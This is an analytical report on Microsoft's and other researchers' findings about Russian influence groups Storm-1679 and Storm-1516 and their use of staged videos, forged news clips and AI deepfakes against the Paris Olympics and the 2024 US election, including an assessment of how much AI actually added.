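# Microsoft's reporting on Russian influence operations that use AI, 2023 to 2026

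## Microsoft's threat analysis team and the Russian groups it tracks

The Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) tracks influence operations, which are coordinated and usually covert efforts by or for a state to change what a foreign public believes or does. Since 2023 it has reported on Russian groups that use generative AI, software that produces text, images, sound or video on request. The two best known are Storm-1679 and Storm-1516. Storm-1679 forges news clips and official warnings, and made the fake documentary "Olympics Has Fallen" with an imitation of Tom Cruise's voice. Storm-1516 makes videos in which false witnesses accuse politicians of crimes. Universities, governments and other companies track the same groups, often under other names, and don't always agree with Microsoft about who is behind the groups.

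### Where MTAC came from and what it can see

On 14 June 2022 Microsoft (2022) announced that it would buy Miburo, a small company that studied foreign information operations in 16 languages, and it completed the purchase on 1 July. Clint Watts, a former US Army officer and FBI agent (GeekWire, *Microsoft to acquire cyber threat analysis startup Miburo*), had founded the company in 2012 (CRN, *Microsoft Acquires Firm That Specializes In Identifying Foreign Cyber Threats*). The announcement put Miburo's staff in Microsoft's Customer Security and Trust organisation and did not mention the Microsoft Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) by name. Watts links the company to MTAC, as Defense One (2024) identified him as the centre's head in September 2024.

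Microsoft says the job of its Threat Analysis Center (MTAC) is to track influence operations and the misuse of AI in them. These operations happen mostly in public and don't require hacking. Microsoft's better-known reports on hackers come from a sister team, the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC), and rely on technical evidence such as malicious code, server addresses and traces of a break-in. When an operation uses hacking to support propaganda, MTAC adds political context to MSTIC's technical findings.

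Microsoft's *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) gives a fair idea of the evidence MTAC uses. Its analysts followed videos on Telegram and X, noted view counts, and watched one network move its websites to new addresses after the US government seized the old ones. They also wrote that employees of ANO Dialog, a Russian state organisation, had created two propaganda outlets, but didn't explain how they knew. X and Telegram belong to other companies, so MTAC presumably sees little more there than any outside researcher does.

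### Storm, Flood and the other names

Microsoft names the groups it tracks after weather. A state hacking group takes a family name that stands for its country, such as Blizzard for Russia or Typhoon for China. Influence groups from all countries take the name Flood, including the Russian group Ruza Flood and the Iranian group Sefid Flood. "Storm" with a four-digit number is a provisional label for a new or developing cluster of activity. Microsoft keeps the label until it reaches "high confidence about the origin or identity of the actor", and then gives the group a permanent name or merges it into an existing one. Storm-1099, a network of cloned news sites, had already been renamed Ruza Flood in the October 2024 version of Microsoft's public list.

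Microsoft can link a group to a country while the group still has only a Storm number, as it did when it called Storm-1516 Russian. Both groups discussed here now have permanent names too, although most other researchers still use the numbers.

| Microsoft's provisional name | Microsoft's permanent name | Names in use elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-1099 | Ruza Flood | Doppelganger, RRN |
| Storm-1679 | Oka Flood | Matryoshka (French: Matriochka), Operation Overload |
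| Storm-1516 | Neva Flood | CopyCop (a partial match) |

These matches are rough, as the last row shows. Microsoft lists CopyCop as another name for Neva Flood. VIGINUM, the French government's agency against foreign digital interference, instead describes CopyCop as a separate network of fake news sites in a report on Storm-1516 that its parent body, the SGDSN, published in May 2025. The network had at least 293 sites by that March. Storm-1516 almost always uses it, but so do other Russian operations, so a story on a CopyCop site may not come from Storm-1516. Microsoft's own list is also untidy, as it still had separate rows for Storm-1516 and Neva Flood in April 2026.

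Russian groups are hard to tell apart partly because each research team defines them by the accounts and servers it happens to see, and Russian operations share both. Sadowski and Wahlstrom (2026), in *The Bear Necessities*, a study from Google's threat intelligence group, add that groups reacting to the same events often produce similar material without coordinating. The Russian state also hires contractors, which hides who is in charge. In a case from 2026, described in *Storm-1516 influencer network routinely promotes Russian drones to the Western audience*, the independent researchers of gnidaproject found the group's influencers on X spreading what amounted to advertisements for Russian attack drones. They could not tell whether one centre had ordered this or whether somebody running part of the network was working for several parties.

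### The two groups

Storm-1679 mainly impersonates other organizations, usually in fake news clips that carry a real outlet's name and graphics. For months in 2024 it concentrated on France and the Paris Olympics. MTAC treated Storm-1679 and Storm-1099 as two groups working simultaneously toward the same goal, which TechRadar's *Microsoft reveals major Russian cyber threats that looked to target Paris Olympics* described as scaring people away from the Games. In September 2024 Storm-1679 shifted its focus to Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. It has remained active since. VIGINUM's deputy head, Anne-Sophie Dhiver, told IRIS (2026), a French research institute, that Storm-1679 and Storm-1516 were behind two of the four foreign interference operations her agency detected around France's municipal elections of March 2026. ISD's *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics*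 (2025) describes the group's influence as underwhelming.

Storm-1516 prefers stories that feature a supposed witness. In the earliest on VIGINUM's list, dated 20 August 2023, a supposed Egyptian journalist claimed that the mother-in-law of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought a $5 million property at an Egyptian resort. That December, the journalist's supposed brother accused Ukrainian intelligence of murdering the journalist. VIGINUM counted 77 such operations up to 5 March 2025, of which 35 targeted Ukraine and its leaders and 42 targeted Western politicians and governments or the exiled Russian opposition. Bloomberg had counted more than 190 stories by April 2026, according to Meduza's summary of its investigation, *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories*. Usually a throwaway account posts the story first and pro-Russian influencers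 later spread it, often after it has appeared in a paid article on a foreign news site. DFRLab's *Storm-1516 operation targets the Baltic states* (2026) documents accounts with earlier ties to the group spreading falsehoods about the Baltic states in August 2026.

### Who runs Storm-1516

DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) reports that Microsoft regards the group as a likely offshoot of the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the "troll factory" of Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. According to VIGINUM, Microsoft also thought in 2024 that IRA veterans might be running Storm-1516 from St Petersburg.

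According to Microsoft's September 2024 report, Russian influence groups all turned on the Democratic candidate in the last 90 days before three consecutive US presidential elections. MTAC attributes this to direction "from the top of the Kremlin". The published evidence is the timing, which is suggestive but weak because, as Sadowski and Wahlstrom argue, groups with the same interests can converge without orders. The report does not name Russian military intelligence, the GRU, as Storm-1516's sponsor.

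Researchers at Clemson University, who spotted the operation before Microsoft named it, also linked it to Prigozhin's circle by studying how its stories spread. In a 2024 report led by Patrick Warren and Darren Linvill, they identified the Foundation to Battle Injustice and the BRICS Journalist Association as amplifiers (Defense One, 2024). Prigozhin created the foundation in 2021, and the association depends on it.

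VIGINUM found much the same pattern and some firmer links. At least 17 of the news outlets that carried Storm-1516's stories had earlier carried material for the IRA's organisation, which VIGINUM calls Project Lakhta. In October 2023 Storm-1516 put out a false testimony, apparently to publicise a website about Ukraine's Azov battalion that had been registered only ten days before. VIGINUM ties that site to Lakhta with high confidence, and the overlap is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Even so, VIGINUM says it cannot confirm all the links Microsoft described. It suggests that Prigozhin's old resources passed to Storm-1516 after his death in August 2023, though the first Storm-1516 story on its own list appeared three days before he died.

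John Mark Dougan's role is the best documented. He is a former American police officer who has lived in Russia since 2016, and VIGINUM holds him responsible for registering and maintaining the CopyCop sites. The evidence is that early sites in the network shared servers with personal sites that Dougan openly claimed as his own. It is less certain whether he also helps write the stories. The Ukrainian Week's *Storm-1516 and rise of Russia’s disinformation networks* reports that the European Union sanctioned him in December 2025 for running a network of fake websites, and that Russia gave him a state medal the same month.

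The case against the GRU depends much more on intelligence services. In October 2024 the *Washington Post*, using documents from a European service, reported that an officer, Yury Khoroshenky, had financed and coordinated the operation. It said he belonged to Unit 29155, a part of the GRU associated with sabotage and assassination attempts. On 31 December the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow think tank, over deepfakes and false stories about candidates in the US election, and said the GRU had supported the centre's work.

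VIGINUM repeats these claims but states that it cannot confirm that Khoroshenky or the unit played a direct role. It adds circumstantial evidence. A 2022 conference programme lists a man with a nearly identical name as the think tank's deputy director, at an event that Dougan also attended. Leaked records list a Khoroshenky at the address of GRU headquarters. VIGINUM's English summary therefore calls him "a potential officer" of the unit. The French foreign ministry's *France strongly condemns Russian actors and their intermediaries* (2025) likewise says only that some of those involved are close to the Russian government.

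According to Meduza's summary of a Bloomberg investigation, Ukrainian intelligence officials go further, saying that Unit 29155 paid for Storm-1516's servers and AI tools and that Khoroshenky coordinates the group. The Ukrainian Week's account of the same investigation instead says that he coordinates between Storm-1516 and a hacker group called Ember Bear. Ukraine has an obvious interest in the accusation because it is at war with Russia and is Storm-1516's main target, but the US Treasury's finding lends it some support.

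The claim has come to sound more certain as it has been repeated. *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation*, a press article, cites VIGINUM and says outright that the GRU runs the campaign, but VIGINUM's 2025 report did not go that far. The accounts are compatible, because people from Prigozhin's old network could be making the stories with GRU money while Dougan keeps the websites running.

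Microsoft assesses that the teams behind Ruza Flood almost certainly work at ANO Dialog's direction and spread the messages the Russian Presidential Administration wants, and US government disclosures support this. In the same report, Microsoft describes Storm-1679 only as "Russia-affiliated".

### Three ways to make a fake

Much of this material does not involve deepfakes, though news coverage tends to apply the term to all of it. The difference matters when judging what AI has added.

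The oldest method is ordinary editing, such as pasting a broadcaster's logo onto a clip or altering a document in an image editor. VIGINUM's examples from Storm-1516 include a forged invoice for a €4.5 million Bugatti that Zelensky's wife had supposedly bought, and a fake article from the British newspaper *The Independent* that was mistakenly dated later than the day it first appeared.

Performers in Storm-1516's staged videos play witnesses, victims or whistleblowers. VIGINUM estimates that the group recruited people to appear on screen or record a voice-over for more than half of its 77 operations. In September 2023, one woman posed as an employee of the Cartier shop in New York; fact-checkers identified her as a student who had lived in St Petersburg. The acting is often poor, and most performers read from a script, many of them in French or English with a strong Eastern European accent.

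A deepfake is audio or video made or altered with AI so that a person seems to say or do something they did not. VIGINUM sees signs that Storm-1516 has used AI-made voices and faces since at least February 2024. One probable case is three recordings of a phone call that never took place between Barack Obama and his former adviser David Axelrod. With AI, the group could also show a whistleblower's face instead of hiding an actor's.

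One item can combine these methods, for instance by laying a synthetic voice over a filmed scene. A staged video made without AI can also appear on a website that AI mostly wrote, because CopyCop fills its sites with real news articles that AI has reworded. AI-made video made up a larger share in 2025 and 2026.

### Four measures of effect

Reports on these groups usually give view counts. A platform counts a view each time it displays a post, whether or not the person watches the video to the end, so one person can account for several views. According to VIGINUM, Storm-1516's stories regularly get millions of views on X, and sometimes tens of millions when all the posts about a story are added together. These totals are an upper limit on reach, the number of people who were shown the content.

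Engagement is the number of likes, reposts and replies that accounts give a post. Engaging with a post takes more effort than viewing it, but an angry reply or a correction counts as much as agreement.

Bots, which are accounts run by software, can inflate view counts by loading posts and engagement by liking or reposting them. Platforms tend to show busy posts to more users, so this fake activity can also attract some real viewers. People can do this too. VIGINUM cites an X user who admitted taking $100 to post one of Storm-1516's videos, and a group of at least 194 fake users who promoted its stories in the comment sections of British and American news sites.

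Share of conversation measures how much of the discussion of a subject is about a particular story. Clemson's researchers, quoted by VIGINUM, calculated that the tale of the murdered Egyptian journalist appeared in 35% of the posts on X containing the word "Zelensky" during the 48 hours after its release. This percentage is more informative than a raw total because it compares the story with the other posts people were making. However, it covers only one keyword on one platform for two days, and bots that post the keyword can distort it.

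None of these figures measures a change of belief. To measure that, a researcher would have to survey or experiment on people who saw a story and compare them with similar people who did not. VIGINUM says Storm-1516's real impact on public debate is difficult to estimate. There is some evidence of influence on senior politicians. Meduza recounts that JD Vance, then a US senator, repeated the group's claim that Zelensky's associates had bought two yachts with stolen aid money. He did so while explaining why he opposed further support for Ukraine, which shows that the story reached him and was useful to him, but not that it formed his view.

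## The campaign against the Paris Olympics, June 2023 to August 2024

### The Cameo videos

In July 2023 pro-Russian social media channels began circulating videos in which American celebrities, including the actors Elijah Wood and John McGinley and the boxer Mike Tyson, pleaded with someone called "Vladimir" to get help for substance abuse. The recordings were real, but the celebrities had probably made them through Cameo, a website where customers pay for personal greetings, and Microsoft believes they did not know what the videos were for. Somebody then added emojis, links and sometimes a news outlet's logo to make each greeting look like a public appeal to Volodymyr Zelensky, whom Russian officials have long falsely accused of taking drugs. The first video carried Ukrainian flags, the watermark of the celebrity news site TMZ, and links to a rehabilitation centre and one of Zelensky's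 social media pages.

Seven of these videos had appeared by late October, according to Microsoft's *Russian threat actors dig in, prepare to seize on war fatigue* (2023). On 17 August the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti covered McGinley's video as if he had been addressing Zelensky.

None of this required AI, since real celebrities appeared and spoke for a fee. Microsoft said in a blog post about its December report that Russian propagandists had not yet shown sophisticated use of AI in influence operations.

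At that point Microsoft attributed the videos to an unknown Russia-aligned group, and a series of fake news clips to unknown pro-Russian actors. The clips dated back to April 2022 and imitated the BBC, Al Jazeera and Euronews. Six months later, Microsoft's *Russian influence efforts converge on 2024 Paris Olympic Games* (2024) attributed the celebrity videos to Storm-1679 and described forged news clips as the group's main tactic. It cited the December report for the attribution of the videos, although that report had named no group, and it didn't explain what new evidence supported the change. One possible link is that some of the edited greetings advertised a film that Microsoft also attributes to Storm-1679, with QR codes leading to the Telegram channel that hosted it.

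### "Olympics Has Fallen"

Storm-1679 released the film on Telegram in June 2023. The film posed as a Netflix documentary narrated by Tom Cruise, who was not involved. Its title plays on *Olympus Has Fallen*, a 2013 American action film.

Microsoft identifies only the narrator's voice as AI-made. The makers otherwise used more ordinary forgery, copying Netflix's opening sequence and branding and inventing five-star reviews from the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the BBC. Microsoft also mentions "slick computer-generated special effects", but such effects long predate generative AI.

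The script, which Microsoft calls strange and meandering, attacks the leaders of the International Olympic Committee (IOC), especially Thomas Bach, its president at the time. TVP World's *Russia makes fake Tom Cruise movie to trash 2024 Olympics* quotes the imitation Cruise as saying that Bach "isn't even a fake god, he's just a copycat of Autolycus", a thief in Greek myth.

The group worked hard to promote the film. Posts on Telegram feeds that normally carried pro-Kremlin material directed readers to scan a QR code that led to a channel named after the film. The doctored Cameo greetings made American celebrities appear to recommend the film. Myth Detector's *False information about the Paris Olympics disseminates* describes a fabricated screenshot of the French newspaper *Sud Ouest* with a QR code for the same channel.

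Microsoft concluded that the film's makers had spent considerable time on it and shown more skill than it saw in most influence campaigns. It gave no viewing figures, and wrote only that the group's accounts had tried to reach Americans and Europeans on several platforms. In November, the IOC (2023) said that social media platforms had removed the film, which it considered part of an organised disinformation campaign, but it did not name Russia. The press continued to cover the film, and according to The Moscow Times (2024) the IOC was still answering questions about it in July 2024.

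The IOC complained about an AI-generated voice a month before Microsoft wrote that Russian propagandists had shown no sophisticated use of AI. The December report discusses the Cameo videos at length but does not mention the film they advertised. Microsoft may not yet have linked the film to a Russian group, or it may not have considered one cloned voice sophisticated.

The dates in Microsoft's account of the motive also conflict. Microsoft says the operations began shortly after the IOC confirmed that Russians could compete in Paris only as neutrals, without their flag, but the news story it cites for that decision is from December 2023, six months after the film came out. Russia's quarrel with the IOC is older than that decision, however, as the committee had barred the country from the 2018 Winter Games over state-sponsored doping.

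### Forged warnings of violence

The film was about corruption, but much of the later material was meant to frighten people away from Paris. A timeline in Microsoft's *How Russia is trying to disrupt the 2024 Paris Olympic Games* (2024) sorts the material into attacks on the IOC, claims of mismanagement and predictions of violence. All three appear in both the last five months of 2023 and the first five of 2024. The predictions of violence have a Soviet precedent. Before the 1984 Los Angeles Games, US officials linked Soviet agents to leaflets warning Olympic committees in several countries that American extremists would target non-white athletes.

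In a clip in the style of Euronews, Storm-1679 claimed that Parisians were buying property insurance because they expected terrorism. In another, with France 24's branding, it claimed that ticket holders had returned 24% of their tickets for the same reason. It also produced fake video press releases from the CIA and from the DGSI, France's domestic intelligence service, telling people to stay away from the Games. Microsoft reported no AI use in any of these. The group worked mostly in English until spring 2024, when its French output rose noticeably. Microsoft read this as a possible attempt to reach the French public directly.

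In autumn 2023, accounts linked to Storm-1679 posted pictures of graffiti, supposedly in Paris, that threatened Israelis attending the Games. Several referred to the 1972 Munich Olympics, where the Palestinian group Black September killed 11 members of the Israeli team and a West German police officer. Microsoft judged the images "likely digitally generated" because it had seen no independent confirmation that the graffiti existed, but it dropped the word "likely" in a blog post published the same day (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft did not specify in either text that the images were made with generative AI, and someone could have made them by pasting designs onto photographs of walls. According to VIGINUM's *Synthèse de la menace informationnelle ayant visé les Jeux Olympiques et Paralympiques* (2024), the French agency's official review of the Games, nobody had been able to show that the photos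 were authentic, a weaker claim than Microsoft's that better fits the published evidence.

In November 2023 a Russian-language account on X posted a video that appeared to come from the Grey Wolves, a Turkish ultranationalist organisation. The video used footage or pictures of the Munich attack to hint at a similar attack in Paris. Many people took it for real, and the Israeli Olympic Committee responded to it. Microsoft said it lacked the information to attribute the video, although heavy promotion by pro-Russian bots suggested that it might belong to the wider campaign. VIGINUM later listed the video as a false-flag operation spread by Telegram channels affiliated with Russia's influence apparatus, and noted that the Grey Wolves had never claimed it.

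| Material | Group named by Microsoft | Microsoft on AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Cameo videos | Storm-1679, from June 2024 | None reported |
| "Olympics Has Fallen" | Storm-1679 | Found in the narrator's voice |
| Euronews clip on insurance | Storm-1679 | None reported |
| France 24 clip on tickets | Storm-1679 | None reported |
| CIA and DGSI warnings | Storm-1679 | None reported |
| Munich graffiti images | Storm-1679 | Suspected digital generation, without specifying AI |
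| Grey Wolves video | None | None reported |

Microsoft did not report any AI use in the clips, but it also did not say that it had tested them for AI, so one of them could have a synthetic voice-over that Microsoft missed or left out of the report.

### The supporting part of Storm-1099

Storm-1099, the Doppelganger network, joined the campaign later and mostly used text. In the two months before June 2024, it increased its anti-Olympic output through its main outlet, Reliable Recent News, and 15 French-language "news" sites. Microsoft found these outlets repeating the claims that the IOC was corrupt and that violence was coming. The network also cloned the sites of *Le Parisien* and *Le Point* to accuse President Emmanuel Macron of showing off with the Games while ignoring poorer citizens. Microsoft did not report any AI use in this material.

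The two groups' work overlapped. In October 2023 Microsoft saw Storm-1099's accounts promoting short fake news clips of the kind it later associated with Storm-1679. VIGINUM found accounts from the same network among those spreading the Munich graffiti pictures. Storm-1099 had also promoted photos of real graffiti, the Stars of David that appeared on Paris walls in October 2023. French authorities suspected four Moldovans of painting them, and two of the suspects reportedly said that a Russian speaker had given them instructions.

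### What Microsoft said about reach

Microsoft published very little about how many people saw the campaign's material. In December 2023 it wrote that the fake news clips had "limited reach", but warned that they could become a credible threat if their makers improved them with AI or found a more credible messenger. Its June 2024 report gives no view counts for the film or the forged warnings. The closest evidence of an effect is the confusion over the Grey Wolves video, which Microsoft had not attributed to anyone.

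On 9 August, two days before the closing ceremony, Microsoft published *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024). In a single sentence on the Olympics, the report says that Storm-1679 had repeatedly used generative AI in its campaigns "to little effect". Microsoft again gave no figures. "Repeatedly" is hard to reconcile with the June report, where the film's narration is the only confirmed case. Microsoft may have seen more AI material than it described, but readers can't check. Microsoft also said that nearly all the groups it followed had tried AI, and that many had since gone back to simple edits, misleading descriptions of real material and trusted logos on false information.

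In a Bloomberg article on Microsoft's June findings, Stone and Zuidijk (2024) wrote that posts like those Microsoft described usually attract little attention and that their effect on public opinion remained an open question.

### The forecasts and what happened

In June 2024 Microsoft expected the campaign to intensify before the opening ceremony on 26 July. It expected video to remain the main medium, but thought Russian groups would probably use more bots and generative AI and publish in more languages. It also thought they might stage protests or provocations near Olympic venues.

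The prediction about AI held up well. On 24 June a sequel appeared on Telegram, *Olympics Has Fallen II: The End of Thomas Bach*, this time posing as an Amazon Prime series narrated by Elon Musk. In *Olympics Has Fallen*, an analysis for the security company McAfee, Mathur and Karnik (2024) found that the sequel's makers had cloned Musk's voice and used AI to match his lips to the new words in footage from a real *Wall Street Journal* interview. The first film had faked only a voice. They counted more than 150,000 viewers of the sequel within a week; Microsoft never gave a figure for the first film. McAfee sells software for detecting deepfakes, which gives it a reason to stress the danger. Its researchers did not attribute the series to Russia, but they thought it came from the makers of the first film.

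Other AI material was less convincing. DFRLab's *Russia-linked operations target Paris 2024 Olympics* (2024) describes an animation of giant bugs attacking Parisians, with a stolen BBC logo and a caption claiming that "Microsoft programmers" had generated it. The animation came from a Telegram channel that often supplies material to Matryoshka, the operation Microsoft calls Storm-1679. Klepper's *Russian disinformation slams Paris and amplifies Khelif claims to undermine the Olympics* (2024) reports that a new fake CIA warning told Americans to avoid the Paris metro, and that French authorities concluded a group linked to the Russian government had made it, probably with AI. VIGINUM's review of the Games discusses forged CIA and DGSI material without mentioning AI. Its explicit examples of AI-made content are a Mandarin video about the filth of the Seine and images of Israeli athletes spread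 by pro-Iranian accounts.

The campaign also used bots, though they did not replace video. A two-minute music video mocked Paris with AI-generated rats and sewage and a human actor playing Macron. Klepper reports that 30,000 bots linked to a Russian group helped to spread it, and that AI translation made it available in 13 languages within days, so Microsoft was right about languages as well. According to DFRLab, the Doppelganger posts of the video that the security company HarfangLab identified had 13,000 views and more than 4,000 reposts. That is about one repost for every three views, which suggests that accounts were reposting automatically to almost nobody. A single post by Aussie Cossack, a pro-Russian propagandist with some 60,000 followers, got 6.6 million views, about 500 times as many as the Doppelganger posts, so the bots' contribution looks modest by comparison.

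The forecast of staged events has less support. VIGINUM records that a photo of a Paris bus-shelter poster, altered to attack the Israeli team, spread widely on 26 July. It does not connect the poster to Russia, and most of the accounts sharing the photo were pro-Palestinian. Shortly before the Games, French police arrested a Russian man on suspicion of working for a foreign power to destabilise the country. The arrest shows official concern about such plots, but it isn't a staged event. VIGINUM monitors online activity, so its review might not include a provocation that failed to spread online.

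The biggest Russian success of the Games was a video that Microsoft attributed to Storm-1516, a group its June report had not mentioned. An almost unused X account posted the video on 21 July. It showed a man in a Palestinian scarf, supposedly from Hamas, promising "rivers of blood" in Paris. Hamas denied any connection. VIGINUM noted that the man's Arabic was correct but his intonation suggested it was not his first language. No one reported that the video used AI. DFRLab counted more than 25 million views on Aussie Cossack's post of the video, far more than any figure available for Storm-1679's Olympic forgeries.

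VIGINUM counted 43 operations against the Games between April 2023 and the end of the Paralympics on 8 September 2024. They came from several countries, including China, Iran and Azerbaijan, and most were opportunistic. Most also stayed within small circles of accounts and had no real effect on the running of the events. This finding is compatible with the very high view counts on X, because VIGINUM assessed the French-language debate and Aussie Cossack's audience was largely outside it.

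Fakes gained the most in France when a French public figure with a large audience shared them, as happened with the Hamas video. VIGINUM also found that some public debunkings had exposed fakes to people who probably would not have seen them otherwise. Matryoshka appeared to be exploiting this by sending its own forgeries to fact-checkers. The agency credited journalists and civil society with helping to contain the operations, but cautioned that a steady flow of divisive stories could do long-term damage even if each one failed.

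## Staged videos and deepfakes in the 2024 US election

### How Storm-1516 spreads a story

Storm-1516 had already been working on the American presidential election for about three months when it released its Hamas video before the Paris Olympics. Microsoft's *Nation-states engage in US-focused influence operations ahead of US presidential election* (2024), published on 17 April, described Storm-1516's method when most of the group's stories were still about Ukraine.

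A Storm-1516 story begins with a video in which someone claiming to be a whistleblower or citizen journalist makes an accusation. The group posts the video on a channel created for the purpose. Websites posing as news outlets then report the accusation. They seem unconnected to the channel or to each other, but the group manages some of them and has ties to others. Some are based in the Middle East and Africa, while others, such as DC Weekly, look American. Next, Russian expatriates, officials and sympathisers share the coverage. Days or weeks later, Americans repeat the story, probably without knowing where it came from.

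Each stage makes the story harder to trace to its makers. An American who looks for the source of a post finds a news article based on the account of a named witness. This helps explain why bad acting has done the group so little harm. In *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (October 2024), Microsoft called most of the group's content clearly scripted and unconvincing, and said the group's strength was in building up a superficial trail of evidence.

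According to VIGINUM, 45 of the 77 operations it counted, including the first 17, began on throwaway accounts. Journalists exposed dozens of these accounts, but the platforms suspended few. In other cases the group very probably paid an outsider to post the story first, or published it directly on one of the CopyCop sites.

Storm-1516 turned to the US election in late April 2024. It began with claims that the CIA was running a troll farm in Kyiv to defeat Donald Trump, that the FBI had wiretapped his home, and that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of him. In August, Microsoft ranked Storm-1516 the most effective of the three Russian groups it had seen trying to influence the election. VIGINUM counted at least twelve Storm-1516 operations targeting the election between April and November.

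### The false hit-and-run story

The Russian groups had been targeting Joe Biden, and Microsoft thought they struggled at first to adjust after he withdrew in July. Storm-1516 began producing stories about Kamala Harris, his replacement, in late August.

On 2 September, a website for a nonexistent San Francisco television station, KBSF-TV, claimed that Harris had hit a 13-year-old girl with her car in 2011, driven off and left her paralysed. In a five-minute video, a young woman in a wheelchair said she "cannot remain silent anymore". Microsoft identified her as a performer and attributed the operation to Storm-1516. The site was set up as a WordPress blog on 20 August, according to CBS News' *Sham U.S. news site spreads false claims about Kamala Harris*, and went offline two days after publishing the story.

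The forgery was careless. The woman's name was spelled "Alicia" in the video and "Alisha" in the article. Her chest X-ray appeared to come from a medical journal and was dated 2004, seven years before the supposed accident, and the picture of the crash came from Guam in 2018. San Francisco police found no record of the incident. Hany Farid, a specialist in manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, tested the woman's voice and face for CBS News and found no evidence of AI.

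US intelligence agencies also concluded that Russian influence actors had staged the video. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates those agencies, reported this in its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024).

Microsoft's figures for the hit-and-run video are imprecise. In its September report, Microsoft gave "millions of views" only for a different Storm-1516 video, but in a blog post on the report, *Russian election interference efforts focus on the Harris-Walz campaign*, it credited both videos with millions. In October it reported "millions of impressions" for the hit-and-run video across social media. CBS News reported over 7 million views for X posts featuring the article and the video. Users began pointing out the story's flaws as soon as it appeared, so some of those views may have come from people sharing it to mock it.

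### A staged attack and a fake billboard

The other Storm-1516 video showed what its promoters said were Harris supporters attacking someone who had been at a Trump rally. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) describes two Black men in it beating a bloodied white woman. Microsoft believed the group wanted to stir up racial as well as political tension. X users shared the video thousands of times, and one commented that this kind of thing starts civil wars.

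Storm-1679 also released two videos about Harris in early September. One showed a fake Times Square billboard with false claims about her policies. A Telegram channel claimed that Trump supporters had paid for the billboard "to troll the Democrats", according to Michigan Public's *Microsoft says Russia’s election interference efforts have pivoted to Harris and Walz*. The video had more than 100,000 views on X within four hours of its release on Telegram.

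In September 2024 the group also started posting its videos on X, including forgeries in the style of Fox News, the FBI and the technology magazine *Wired*. Since the summer of 2023 it had uploaded them to Russian-language Telegram channels, where few Americans would come across them. Although the forgeries had not improved, they reached more Americans on X. Microsoft found that the videos drew more engagement there than on Telegram, but it published no numbers.

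Fortune noted that none of the material in Microsoft's September report appeared to involve generative AI.

### The Harris deepfake and the Walz video

In mid-September, Russian-language accounts on X and Telegram posted a deepfake video of Harris in which an AI-made version of her voice complained that Trump would not "even die with dignity", a reference to the attempts to assassinate him. Microsoft blamed Russian influence actors without naming a group. The video drew little engagement, but it reached tens of thousands of views on X after a correspondent for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, posted it on 23 September.

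Two days later Storm-1516 released an interview with a supposed park ranger who accused Harris of killing an endangered rhinoceros in Zambia. The group uploaded it to a YouTube channel that held no other videos, and an RT correspondent then promoted the story with a link to one of the group's usual websites. Microsoft's October report called the interview staged and did not mention AI. The accompanying Microsoft blog post, *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and China step up influence* (2024), introduced the same video as an example of "AI-enhanced deepfake videos" about Harris. The report's description is more detailed and probably more accurate, which would mean the video was not a deepfake.

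On 16 October a video with a false accusation against Tim Walz, Harris's running mate, appeared on X, where it got nearly 5 million views in less than a day. Microsoft attributed the video to Storm-1516 with moderate confidence. In ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024), US intelligence agencies attributed the accusation to Russian influence actors, citing new intelligence and signs of manipulation, but did not name the group.

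It is still unclear whether the Walz video was a deepfake. Microsoft saw signs of manipulation but noted that other researchers were unsure of its type and extent. VIGINUM calls the video a probable deepfake and cites press reports that its makers copied a real person's appearance. If VIGINUM is right, one of the two most widely seen fakes in Microsoft's October report used AI, although Microsoft wrote in that report that traditional methods had "much more impact and reach" than AI content.

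Microsoft supported that statement by citing the hit-and-run video's millions of impressions. The comparison is weak even without the Walz video. Storm-1516 spread the hit-and-run story through a fake news site and accounts with hundreds of thousands of followers, whereas the Harris deepfake started on Russian-language accounts. Either of these differences in distribution, which are unrelated to AI, could explain the gap in views.

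### Clint Watts's argument

Clint Watts, the head of MTAC, had made the general case against deepfakes at the Billington Cybersecurity Summit in early September. His team had logged every use of AI by a state that it saw online, and had found hundreds in 14 months. He said the Russian groups had all tried deepfakes and then "moved back to bread and butter, small video manipulations", according to Breaking Defense's *Deepfakes deepfail*. Later that month he told the Associated Press that many foreign groups had found AI "probably more time-consuming and not more effective".

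Watts's first reason was that audiences are good at spotting fakes of famous people. Someone who has watched Putin, Zelensky or an American candidate for years notices when a fake isn't quite right. He thought people spotted fakes best in public, where many of them examine the same video and discuss it. People on their own "tend to get duped", he said in remarks reported by The Washington Times (2024).

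Putting a news agency's logo on a video, or altering part of a real recording, also takes far less work than generating a whole scene. Watts thought that video generators, including OpenAI's Sora, were "mostly not quite there", and that their output missed cultural details that AI-written text could already get right. Microsoft had written in April that fake news stories with stolen logos got several times more views and shares than any fully synthetic video it had assessed.

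Audio was the exception, because a convincing voice needs less computing power than a convincing video and gives listeners none of the visual clues that expose a fake. In April, Microsoft gave the example of a recording from Slovakia's election campaign in which a Slovak politician and a journalist seemed to be talking. Watts added that audio works best in a crisis, when people "fall for things they wouldn't normally fall for".

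Finally, he thought AI lacked original ideas. He had seen propagandists come up with brilliant stories, but said, "I've never seen an AI come up with one yet." A group could use a language model to produce more content, but that content wouldn't necessarily be good.

Watts did see a use for language models in writing more text in foreign languages, which he called their most overlooked value. Chinese groups used deepfakes more heavily than Russian ones, and he linked this to the Chinese groups' trouble understanding foreign cultures. They had fewer people with experience abroad and more AI tools to make up for it. If he is right, the Russians went back to older methods partly because they were already good at them, so their choice is poor evidence about what AI could do for a group without those skills.

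### What the tally counted

"Hundreds of instances" is a count of how often Microsoft noticed Russia, Iran and China using AI. Watts gave no breakdown by country and didn't say how many instances were videos or how many people saw them. It is also unclear what counted as one instance. A website that publishes thousands of AI-written articles could be one instance or several thousand.

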